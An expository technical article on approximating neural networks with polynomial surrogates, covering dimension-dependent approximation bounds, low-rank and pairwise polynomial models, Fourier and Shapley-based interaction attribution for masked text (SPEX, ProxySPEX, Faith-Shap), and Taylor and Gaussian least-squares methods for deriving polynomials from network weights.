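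At a fixed total degree, the number of coefficients grows only like a power of the number of inputs, d. The growth becomes exponential when the degree in each variable must stay high, because a polynomial of degree n in each variable has (n + 1)^d coefficients. Suppose L = 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. For two inputs, the bound πdL/n meets the tolerance at degree 63 per variable, which means 4096 coefficients. For ten inputs, it does so at degree 315, which means about 10^25 coefficients. For 768 inputs, the number of coefficients has more than 3,300 digits.

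If we knew only that a function was Lipschitz continuous, a cleverer approximation method would not help much. According to Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, the worst-case error from N values of a function with d inputs falls like N^(−1/d) for Lipschitz functions and like N^(−s/d) for functions with s continuous derivatives. With 768 inputs and two derivatives, each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of values needed by 10^384. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) attributes this curse of dimensionality to the class of functions, whatever the approximation method. Li, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks*, prove the same kind of rate for approximation by one-layer tanh networks with fixed inner weights, and show that it is the best possible for such networks.

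### Infinitely smooth and still intractable

*Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) proves that even infinitely many derivatives do not cancel out the effect of dimension, although the exponent s/d suggests that enough of them would. The result covers infinitely differentiable functions on the unit cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1. An algorithm may take any n linear measurements of the function, such as values or derivatives at chosen points. Each measurement may depend on the results of earlier ones, and the algorithm may combine the results in any way. The error is the uniform error for the worst function in the class.

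With fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, that error is 1, which is no better than guessing zero without measuring anything. For 50 inputs the threshold is about 34 million measurements, and for 768 it is about 4 × 10^115. For any fixed d, the error eventually falls faster than every power of 1/n, but only after exponentially many measurements. Krieg and Ullrich point out that all the functions in this class are analytic.

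The proof is easiest on the cube from −1 to 1, where the threshold is 2^d. It uses functions that are linear in each variable separately, which are weighted sums of the 2^d products of distinct inputs, including the constant 1. On an interval of length 2, the slope of a straight line cannot exceed its maximum absolute value, so no partial derivative of such a function exceeds the function's maximum absolute value. Scaling that maximum to 1 therefore puts the function in the class. With fewer than 2^d measurements, some nonzero function of this kind gives zero on all of them. Its negative does too, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both and is off by at least 1 for one of them. On the cube from 0 to 1, Novak and Woźniakowski group the inputs in pairs and treat each sum, such as x₁ + x₂, as a single variable of range 2, which halves the exponent.

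No polynomial of degree below d approximates the product x₁x₂⋯x_d with an error below 1 everywhere on the cube [−1, 1]^d. Every term of such a polynomial lacks at least one variable, so multiplying the polynomial by the product and averaging over all the corners gives zero. But the product is always 1 or −1 at the corners, so a polynomial with error below 1 would have the same sign as the product at each of them, and the average would be positive, which is a contradiction. With 768 inputs, an error below 1 therefore requires degree 768, even though the product is very smooth and has only one nonzero coefficient.

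Novak and Woźniakowski also get exponential lower bounds for mean-squared error, if the size of the derivatives is measured by the same average. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class with square-integrable mixed derivatives where deterministic methods need exponentially many samples, but random sampling needs only on the order of d^(ln(1/ε)) for an expected mean-square error of ε. Random sampling still needs exponentially many samples for uniform error on Novak and Woźniakowski's class.

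### Smooth classes that escape

Smoothness helps if it limits the inputs' combined effect. Vybíral (2013), in *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions*, divides the largest absolute value of each partial derivative of order k by β!, where β lists how many times the derivative is taken in each variable and β! is the product of the factorials of those counts. For every k, the results must sum to at most 1. At k = 1, the largest slopes in all d directions must therefore add up to at most 1, whereas Novak and Woźniakowski allow each of them to be 1.

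For functions in this class, the power series around the centre of the cube from −1/2 to 1/2, cut off after degree k, has an error of at most 2^(−(k+1)) on that cube for any number of inputs. Degrees 3, 6 and 9 are therefore enough for errors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With d inputs, estimating the coefficients takes C(d + k, k) function values. For degree 3, this number grows only like d³, but it is still 76 million for 768 inputs. A neuron tanh(w·x + b) belongs to this class if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1.

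Krieg and Ullrich collect other conditions that work. In one, the inputs have a known order of importance and the function hardly varies with most of them. In another, the function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few inputs. For mean-squared error, the number of samples needed then grows like a power of d if the number of inputs per part grows no faster than log d. Krieg and Ullrich consider this kind of structure more promising than smoothness, but reject the general claim that smoothness does not help.

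### One hidden layer, one neuron at a time

A network with one hidden layer has a useful structure of its own, since each neuron depends on its inputs only through a single weighted sum. Write the network as

f(x) = c + v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N).

On the cube from −1 to 1, the weighted sum of neuron j stays within R_j of b_j, where R_j is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Let p_j be the best polynomial of degree n for φ on that interval, and e_j its error. Putting p_j in place of φ in every neuron gives a polynomial of total degree at most n, and

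error ≤ |v₁|e₁ + … + |v_N|e_N.

For ReLU, neuron j has an error only if its corner lies inside the interval, which means |b_j| < R_j. Its weighted sum then stays between −2R_j and 2R_j, so e_j is at most about 0.28R_j/n for even n. Hence

error ≤ (0.28/n) · S, where S = |v₁|R₁ + … + |v_N|R_N.

If S = 10, a polynomial of degree 30 brings the error below 0.1, whether the network has two inputs or 768. Any activation function with slope at most 1 satisfies the same kind of bound, with π/(2(n + 1)) in place of 0.28/n. For smooth activation functions, the errors e_j fall geometrically or faster as the degree grows, at the same rates as in one variable.

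The SiLU network from the first section is an example of the method at degree 2. Both of its weighted sums, x + y and x − y, lie between −2 and 2. On that interval, the best quadratic for SiLU is about 0.5t + 0.19t² + 0.025, with an error of 0.025. Substituting it for SiLU in both neurons gives the surrogate y + 0.76xy. Its maximum error equals the bound of 0.05, compared with an error of 0.24 for the power-series quadratic on the same square.

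The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the bound, but it can affect the bound through the weights. For example, a random weight vector of length 1 has R_j of about 22 when d = 768. A network with small weights also cannot closely match the product x₁x₂⋯x_d when d is large. A polynomial needs degree d to approximate this product, so a one-layer ReLU network that matches it closely for 768 inputs must have S of at least about 2,700.

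A polynomial of low degree can still have many coefficients. One of degree 30 in 768 inputs has about 10^54 when multiplied out, but it needs only 31 per neuron, plus the network's own weights, if it is left as a sum over neurons. The degrees multiply across hidden layers, so degree 30 in each of two layers gives a polynomial of degree up to 900.

### Additive, pairwise and low-rank polynomials

The simplest way to limit the number of terms is to forbid interactions. An additive model is a sum of one-variable functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and a pairwise model adds functions of two inputs. The table lists the number of coefficients for 768 inputs. Its last row is for low-rank polynomials, built from 100 weighted sums at each degree above 1.

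| Terms allowed | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 296,065 | 76,088,705 | about 3.2 × 10^16 |
| At most two inputs per term | 296,065 | 885,889 | 6,190,465 |
| One input per term | 1,537 | 2,305 | 5,377 |
| Rank 100 | 77,669 | 154,569 | 462,169 |

Additive models are easy to plot, with one curve per input, but a single interaction between inputs can make them inaccurate. For any additive model, the values at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the square have the same sum as the values at the other two corners. For the SiLU network, these sums differ by about 3.05. The errors at the four corners must account for this difference, so every additive surrogate has an error of at least 0.76 at some corner. Adding the term 0.76xy to the additive model y reduces the error from 0.76 to 0.05.

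A low-rank polynomial can include interactions among all the inputs. It has the form

P(x) = b + u·x + Σ λ_i(u_i·x)² + Σ μ_i(v_i·x)³ + …,

where each sum runs over r weighted sums of the inputs. A term of degree k in full generality has about d^k coefficients, but r weighted sums need only about rd. The neuron-by-neuron surrogate already has this form, with the network's own weight vectors as the u_i and v_i, so its rank is at most the number of hidden neurons.

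At degree 2, we can often shorten the sum further by using eigenvectors. If we keep the r eigenvalues of largest absolute value, the uniform error on inputs of length at most R is R² times the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues. For standard Gaussian inputs, the variance lost is twice the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. A quadratic is therefore compressible if its eigenvalues shrink quickly, but the number of inputs does not guarantee this.

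Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, trained low-rank models directly on data. They assume that the λ_i shrink exponentially, in which case a rank on the order of a power of log d is enough. They checked this assumption on a model that identifies 200 bird species from 278 attributes, and found that exponential decay fit well. The table compares their simpler models with an ordinary neural network.

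| Dataset | Inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, accuracy | 146,016 | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 278 | 77.9% | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Forest cover, accuracy | 54 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 96.9% |
| California house prices, error | 8 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.501 |

A full quadratic for the newsgroup posts would have had 10.7 billion coefficients per class. But the models did worst on the two datasets with the fewest inputs, mostly because they lacked flexibility in single variables. When Dubey and colleagues first passed each input through a small learned function, a model with pairwise terms reached an error of 0.491 on house prices. On forest cover, a model with three-way terms and eight such functions per input reached 94.1% accuracy.

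The simpler models are not quite polynomials in the original inputs, because Dubey and colleagues take square roots before forming pairs and cube roots before forming triples. For positive inputs, a pair contributes √(x_i x_j) instead of x_i x_j. Dubey and colleagues also trained the models on the correct answers, so these figures measure accuracy, not faithfulness.

Dubey and colleagues also tested how many terms people can use. They showed participants the largest terms behind a prediction and asked which of two bird species the model had chosen. With seven terms, participants were right 71% of the time for the pairwise model and 67% for a linear one. Showing more than seven terms made them less accurate.

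Later work, such as *Beyond Linear Probes*, has applied polynomials with interaction terms to the internals of networks. Belrose and Rigg's eigenvectors are a rank decomposition of a quadratic surrogate.

An unknown function can be hard to find from samples even if it has low rank. *Tractability of the approximation of high-dimensional rank one tensors* (2014) studies products f₁(x₁)⋯f_d(x_d) on the cube from 0 to 1, where M bounds the r-th derivative of each factor. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d exactly when M is at least 2^r · r!. Then a factor can be zero on half of its interval and reach 1 on the other half, so the product can vanish everywhere except in one of 2^d small cubes, and an algorithm has to search for that cube. *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse* (2019) shows a similar problem for functions of a single weighted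 sum. Anyone who has the network's weights can skip this search, because the weights give the direction in which each neuron varies.

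## What replaces smoothness when the input is text?

A model's output has no derivative with respect to text, because a derivative requires arbitrarily small changes to the input, and the smallest change to a sentence's wording is to add, remove or swap a word. A language model converts each word into a vector, and its output can be a smooth function of those vectors but not of the text itself, since no text lies halfway between "good" and "bad".

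A common alternative is to replace words in a text with a placeholder and record how the model's output changes. For a text of d words, let m_i = 1 if word i stays and m_i = 0 if it is replaced. The output is then a function of the mask m = (m_1, ..., m_d), which ranges over {0,1}^d, the set of all 2^d lists of d zeros and ones.

The output has to be a single number. For a model that classifies film reviews, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the score for "positive". For a model that writes answers, it uses the average log-probability of the model's original answer, given the masked text.

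### Every function of deletions is a polynomial

For a three-word text, the product m₁(1 − m₂)m₃ equals 1 for the mask that keeps words 1 and 3 and removes word 2, and 0 for every other mask. If we build such a product for every mask, multiply it by the output for that mask, and add up the results, we get a polynomial that equals f on every mask. No variable needs a power above 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so each term is a product of distinct variables and the degree is at most d.

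There is only one such polynomial. The coefficient for a set S of words is

a(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T) over all subsets T of S,

where f(T) is the output when only the words in T stay. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call this the Möbius transform.

Suppose a model gives the review "not very good" and its masked versions these invented scores:

| Words kept | Score |
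|---|---|
| none, "not", "very", or "not very" | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "very good" | 4 |
| "not good" | −2 |
| "not very good" | −1 |

Write n, v and g for the three variables. The formula gives

f = 2g + 2vg − 4ng − nvg.

"Good" adds 2 by itself. "Very" adds 2 if "good" is present, and "not" subtracts 4. These three terms add up to 0, and the cubic term lowers the whole review's score to −1.

An exact polynomial surrogate therefore always exists, but it can have 2^d terms. It is useful only if its low-degree terms alone approximate the network well.

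### How much weight each degree carries

To measure this, replace each m_i with s_i = 2m_i − 1, which is 1 if the word stays and −1 if it goes. The example becomes

f = (3 − 9s_n + 3s_v + 3s_g − s_n s_v − 9s_n s_g + 3s_v s_g − s_n s_v s_g) / 8.

This is the Fourier expansion of f. If all masks are equally likely, products of different sets of s variables are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term's. Dropping all terms above degree k gives the polynomial of degree at most k with the lowest mean-squared error.

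In the example, degree 1 accounts for 51.8% of the variance, degree 2 for 47.6%, and degree 3 for 0.5%. The best linear surrogate, 0.75 − 2.25n + 0.75v + 0.75g, has an R² of 0.52. It gives "not" alone a score of −1.5, while the model gives it 0. The best quadratic surrogate has an R² of 0.995 and is off by exactly 1/8 on every mask.

### Influence instead of a derivative

The influence of word i measures how much the output depends on that word. It is half the difference between the outputs with and without the word, squared and averaged over all masks. The total influence I(f) is the sum over all words. This kind of analysis began with yes-or-no functions, but *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) also defines total influence for real-valued ones. If f only takes the values 1 and −1, I(f) is the average sensitivity, which is the average number of words that would flip the answer if switched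 individually between kept and removed.

Low total influence guarantees that most of the weight is at low degrees. Write F(S) for the Fourier coefficient of a set S. When we subtract the output without word i from the output with it, every term without s_i cancels. Half the difference consists of the terms that contained s_i, with that factor removed. These terms are uncorrelated, so the average square is the sum of F(S)² over the sets that contain i. Adding up over all words counts each set once for every word in it, which gives

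I(f) = the sum of |S| · F(S)² over all sets S.

Each set with k or more words contributes at least k · F(S)² to this sum. Therefore

the sum of F(S)² over sets with |S| ≥ k is at most I(f)/k.

If we scale f to have variance 1, the left side is the share of squared weight at degree k or above, so the best polynomial of degree k − 1 has an R² of at least 1 − I(f)/k. In the example, the total influence after scaling is 1.49, so the bound allows up to 50% of the weight at degree 3, but the actual share is 0.5%.

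The length of the text does not appear in the bound. Suppose a model answers yes on half the masked versions of a 1000-word text, and that in an average version there are 3 words for which masking or unmasking that word alone would flip the answer. Then some polynomial of degree 29 has an R² of at least 0.9. To estimate the total influence I(f), we can pick a mask and a word at random, run the model with and without the word, and square half the difference between the two outputs. We then average this over many such pairs and multiply by d, the number of words.

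A low total influence does not guarantee a small uniform error. *How Low Can Approximate Degree and Quantum Query Complexity be* (2012) proves that, for any yes-or-no function that depends on all d inputs, a small uniform error requires a degree at least of order log d / log log d. The number of terms can also be large. *A new bound for the Fourier-Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2023) cites Ehud Friedgut's theorem that exp(C · I(f)²) coefficients carry almost all the weight of a yes-or-no function, for some constant C. The Fourier-Entropy-Influence conjecture would reduce the exponent to C · I(f).

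### Parity

Parity is 1 if an even number of words are missing and −1 if an odd number are. It equals s₁s₂⋯s_d, the product that needed degree d in the previous section. No polynomial of lower degree is correlated with it, so the best lower-degree approximation is the constant 0, with an R² of 0. Removing or restoring any word flips the output, so the total influence is d, and the tail bound holds with equality at k = d.

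Double negatives behave a little like a parity of two words. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", though the credit belongs to the pair. Longer chains of negation are rare. Theory also gives some reason to expect low degrees. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) credits Hahn and Rofin, and Abbe and colleagues, with establishing that transformers are low degree.

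### SPEX: finding the large coefficients

A 1000-word text has about 8 trillion sets of five words, far too many to test one at a time. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform.

The method starts from eight random masks and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 sums of coefficients of f. Each coefficient lands in one of these sums, more or less at random. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.

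SPEX next identifies the words that this coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 queries with the same group of words switched in every mask, which reverses the coefficient's sign only if the group contains an odd number of the interaction's words. For example, switching word 3 reverses the sign of an interaction between words 3 and 7, but switching both words does not. With enough different groups, the pattern of signs identifies the interaction. Kang and colleagues choose the groups using an error-correcting code, so that the interaction can still be identified when small coefficients in the same sum corrupt some of the signs.

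SPEX does all this for three independent sets of random masks. When it finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may isolate another large coefficient, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more. The procedure took 21,504 queries for texts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1992 words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They masked words in DROP, which requires arithmetic and sorting, and whole sentences in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The table shows the average R² over random masks.

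| Task and input length | SPEX | Linear fit | Quadratic fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too costly | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1024–2047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly | −0.23 |
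| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly | −0.31 |

Interactions clearly matter, but an R² of 0.55 leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. Where fitting a full quadratic was computationally feasible, it often did almost as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, it scored slightly higher (0.59 against 0.57).

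Kang and colleagues report that most of the large coefficients involve fewer than five words. This is weak evidence that higher degrees don't matter, because they set the decoder to find interactions of at most about five words. The short inputs provide better evidence because it was possible to fit every term up to degree 4. For the shortest reviews, R² was 0.96 at degree 2, 0.99 at degree 3 and 1.00 at degree 4, so the classifier's response is nearly quadratic. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, R² was 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84 at the same degrees, so the question-answering model needs at least degree 4.

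### ProxySPEX: using the hierarchy

Butler and colleagues noticed that when a set of words has a large interaction coefficient, its subsets, such as the pairs within a set of three, usually do too. They tested this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions, after running SPEX until R² passed 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one word at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, it was there more than 80% of the time.

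Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one word at each split. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. A tree that checks at most h words on any path is a polynomial of degree at most h, and so is a sum of such trees.

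ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear fit on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

The method depends on the hierarchy. The trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions made of ten random five-word interactions and no lower-degree terms. Each interaction is a parity of five words, so making the first split on any single word does not improve the tree's fit.

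The number of terms also depends on how we write the polynomial. A function that is 1 if at least one of ten words is present has 1023 terms in the m variables, but it can be written as a single "or". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) therefore splits the output into an "and" part and an "or" part, and chooses the split that makes the coefficients smallest in total. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which a few low-order interactions reproduce the output on every masked version of a text. One condition is that the network doesn't rely on extremely high-order interactions, so the result partly assumes that a low-degree polynomial is enough.

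### Shapley values and Faith-Shap

A random mask removes about half the words. For a 500-word text, nearly all masks keep between 200 and 300 words, so R² almost entirely measures how well the surrogate matches the network on badly damaged text. A surrogate can have an R² near 1 and still be wrong about the network's output on the original text.

Shapley values, a popular way to score individual words, use a different weighting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Tsai and colleagues describe them as the coefficients of the best linear fit to f when a mask that keeps k of the d words has a weight proportional to

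1 / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

and the fit must be exact for the full text and for the empty one. Here C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k words. If all masks have equal weight instead, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which make up the linear fit in the table above.

For "not very good", the Shapley values are −7/3 for "not" and 2/3 each for "very" and "good". They add up to −1, the score of the full review. On random masks, however, the linear surrogate with these coefficients has an R² of 0.26, half that of the best linear fit. This is because Shapley values have to add up to the output for the unmasked text but don't have to predict the output for other masks. Kang and colleagues give the same explanation for the large negative R² values of SHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values.

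Faith-Shap extends this to higher degrees by fitting the best polynomial of degree ℓ under the Shapley weighting. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting produces coefficients with four properties:

- They depend linearly on f.
- Interchangeable words get equal coefficients.
- A word that never affects the output gets zero.
- The coefficients add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts.

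With equal weights, the best fit is the Fourier expansion cut off at degree ℓ, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. In the example, the degree-2 Faith-Shap polynomial is exact for the full and empty texts and off by 1/6 on the other six masks. The degree-2 Faith-Banzhaf polynomial is off by 1/8 on all eight.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) builds on this work by fitting a polynomial with any chosen set of interactions and dividing each interaction's coefficient equally among its words. With enough queries, this gives the exact Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) also builds on it, using the fact that Shapley values depend only on the odd-degree Fourier terms. Its method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to find the important odd terms and fits only those. OddSHAP had the best average rank on eight test problems, although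 an older method was more accurate on the only text problem, a 14-word input to DistilBERT.

The restriction to odd degrees also means that Shapley values can be 0 for words that completely determine the output. For example, if the output is 1 when two words are both present or both absent, and −1 otherwise, both words have a Shapley value of 0.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but extracts interactions from them much faster than ProxySPEX does. It can then use the same queries to estimate what the trees missed. This correction gets noisy for larger interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX. This error is the distance from the true interaction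 values, so a low error doesn't make the resulting polynomial faithful. In the "not very good" example, even the exact Shapley values gave an R² of only 0.26.

### One prompt at a time

The polynomial for "not very good" has one variable for each of its three words. It has no variable for "bad", so it can't predict a model's output on "not very bad". Two models that agree on all eight masked versions of "not very good" have the same polynomial, even if they disagree on every other text. High faithfulness over deletions from one prompt is therefore not evidence of faithfulness on other prompts.

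Kang and colleagues studied a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still got the true-or-false question wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among four words (both uses of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but testing it would take other puzzles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was wrong about as often on the same text, but its interactions were different.

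The choice of placeholder matters too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every way of masking has weaknesses, but argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. It is doubtful that the input stays natural for a chat model when half the words are masked, because the model has probably seen little such text in training. As for practical limits, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets, that its interactions are hard to interpret, and that it doesn't suggest how to improve a model's reasoning.

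In principle, a polynomial can cover every text of a given length. It needs a variable for each possible word in each position, equal to 1 if that word is there and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, even three-word texts require 150,000 variables, which give 7.5 billion possible terms of degree 2.

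## How is a polynomial built from a trained network?

SPEX and ProxySPEX find a polynomial by running the model many times and fitting its outputs. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate a polynomial from them instead. Each neuron's weighted sum is a polynomial of degree 1 in the neuron's inputs, so only the activation functions need to be replaced with polynomials. Taylor polynomials are most accurate near one point, least-squares fits minimise the average squared error over a distribution of inputs, and minimax fits minimise the largest error on an interval.

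For the network SiLU(x + y) − SiLU(x − y) from the first section, these methods give three different quadratics:

| Replacement for SiLU | Quadratic | Largest error, inputs between −1 and 1 | R², standard normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor polynomial around 0 | y + xy | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Least squares, standard normal inputs | y + 0.56xy | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Minimax on the interval from −2 to 2 | y + 0.76xy | 0.05 | 0.96 |

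The coefficient of xy differs among the three polynomials because SiLU bends most at zero and straightens out on both sides, so the interaction between x and y weakens as they grow. The Taylor polynomial uses only the bend at zero, while the other two also average over the flatter parts.

### Taylor series, layer by layer

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, extended an earlier Taylor method for one hidden layer to networks of any depth. The procedure has four steps:

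1. Write each first-layer neuron's weighted sum as a polynomial of degree 1 in the inputs.
2. Substitute it into the Taylor series of the activation function around zero, cut off after order q, and multiply out.
3. Combine the resulting polynomials using the next layer's weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output.

For a classifier, the procedure stops before the softmax and returns one polynomial per class.

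Multiplying out the polynomials takes most of the computation. There are 11 ways to split x₁²x₂x₄ into factors, such as x₁² · x₂x₄ or x₁ · x₁x₂x₄, and each can contribute to the coefficient of that term. NN2Poly lists the splits once for each pattern of exponents, then reuses the list for other terms with the same pattern, such as x₃²x₂x₅.

The degree also grows quickly. Taylor polynomials of order 3 in four hidden layers produce a polynomial of degree 3⁴ = 81. NN2Poly therefore drops every term above a chosen degree, such as 2 or 3, at each layer. Morala and colleagues report that the higher coefficients are usually close to zero in practice, but this isn't always so. For example, replacing each tanh in tanh(tanh(x)) with t − t³/3 gives a polynomial of degree 9. At x = 1, the full polynomial gives 0.568 and the version cut to degree 3 gives 0.333, while the true value is 0.642.

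### Why the weighted sums have to stay small

The Taylor series of tanh is

t − t³/3 + 2t⁵/15 − 17t⁷/315 + …

It converges only for |t| < π/2, because tanh has poles at ±iπ/2 and a power series converges only up to the nearest pole. Outside that range, adding terms makes the approximation worse:

| Highest power kept | Value at t = 1 | Value at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.667 |
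| 5 | 0.800 | 3.600 |
| 7 | 0.746 | −3.308 |
| 9 | 0.768 | 7.889 |
| tanh(t) | 0.762 | 0.964 |

The error comes from using the Taylor series, since the best degree-9 polynomial on the interval from −2 to 2 has an error of only about 0.0006. For SiLU and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the Taylor series converges for |t| < π. The series for GELU converges everywhere, though large inputs need many terms. ReLU has no Taylor series around zero because it has a corner there.

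To keep the inputs to tanh within range, Morala and colleagues scale the network's inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and constrain the weights during training. The absolute values of the weights into each hidden neuron, including its bias, must add up to 1. Every weighted sum in the first layer then lies between −1 and 1. Since tanh maps that interval into itself, the weighted sums in every later hidden layer do too.

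One test of the constraint used 500 data points from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus noise and two networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons, one trained with the constraint and one without. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one, whose weighted sums spread further out in deeper layers. The constrained network learned more slowly. In a larger set of simulations with the constraint, the polynomials also matched networks with sigmoid and softplus activations, but those networks had trouble learning the data.

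*nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that can apply these constraints during training. The need to constrain training makes the method much less useful for a network that someone else has already trained. The constraints also push tanh's inputs towards the range where the function is nearly linear, so the polynomial matches the network well partly because the network is simpler.

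A higher degree can increase the error on real data too. For a network that classifies forest cover into seven types, raising the maximum degree from 2 to 3 increased the mean-squared error roughly tenfold for six of the types. Morala and colleagues attribute this to the error growing faster outside the range where the series is accurate. For tanh, t − t³/3 is less accurate than the straight line t once |t| exceeds about 1.59. The method does not detect when this happens, unlike Taylor models, which include a proved bound on the remainder.

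### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, and find the polynomial with the lowest mean-squared error under that distribution. They need no constraints on the weights. They choose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest assumptions about the data. Their formulas cover networks with one hidden layer, including the feedforward layers inside a transformer.

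The best linear surrogate β·x + α comes from ordinary least squares:

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, f(x)), α = E[f(x)] − β · E[x].

Normally we would estimate these averages from samples. With Gaussian inputs we can calculate them, because each weighted sum y = w·x + b is Gaussian too. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, then gives

Cov(x_j, φ(y)) = Cov(x_j, y) · E[φ′(y)],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Multiplying by Cov(x)⁻¹ turns the covariances between x and y back into the weights w. If neuron i has weights w_i and output weight v_i, the result is

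β = v₁E[φ′(y₁)]w₁ + v₂E[φ′(y₂)]w₂ + …

The best linear surrogate therefore replaces each activation function with a straight line whose slope is the function's average slope. For ReLU, this slope is the probability that the neuron is on.

For a quadratic, we treat every product x_k x_l as an extra input and use least squares again. This requires averages such as E[φ(y)x_k x_l], which are integrals over three correlated variables. Belrose and Rigg reduce them to integrals over y alone by splitting each input into a part that y predicts and a remainder:

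x_k = a_k + c_k y + ε_k.

For Gaussian variables, the remainder ε_k is independent of y and averages zero. Multiplying out the product of x_k and x_l and taking averages gives

E[φ(y)x_k x_l] = c_k c_l E[φ(y)y²] + (a_k c_l + a_l c_k)E[φ(y)y] + (a_k a_l + Cov(ε_k, ε_l))E[φ(y)].

The three averages on the right have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU. If y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, for example, the average of ReLU(y) is

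μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · e^(−μ²/(2σ²)) / √(2π).

For other activation functions, numerical integration in one variable is fast and precise. The same splitting works for products of more than two inputs, so it covers higher degrees.

It also covers gated layers, φ(y)z, because the second weighted sum z is Gaussian too. Computing the linear surrogate then requires E[φ(y)z x_j], the same kind of average with z in place of one input.

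A single Gaussian describes some data badly, such as images of ten digits, which form ten clusters. Belrose and Rigg therefore allow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class. The covariance of two quantities over the mixture is the average of their covariances within the classes, plus the covariance of their class means. The single-Gaussian formulas give both terms.

Fitting a quadratic when the inputs follow a mixture involves a covariance matrix too large for the memory of one graphics card. Images of 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and pairwise products, so the matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead started from the solution for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and refined the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. Because the problem is convex, they expect the result to be very close to the optimum.

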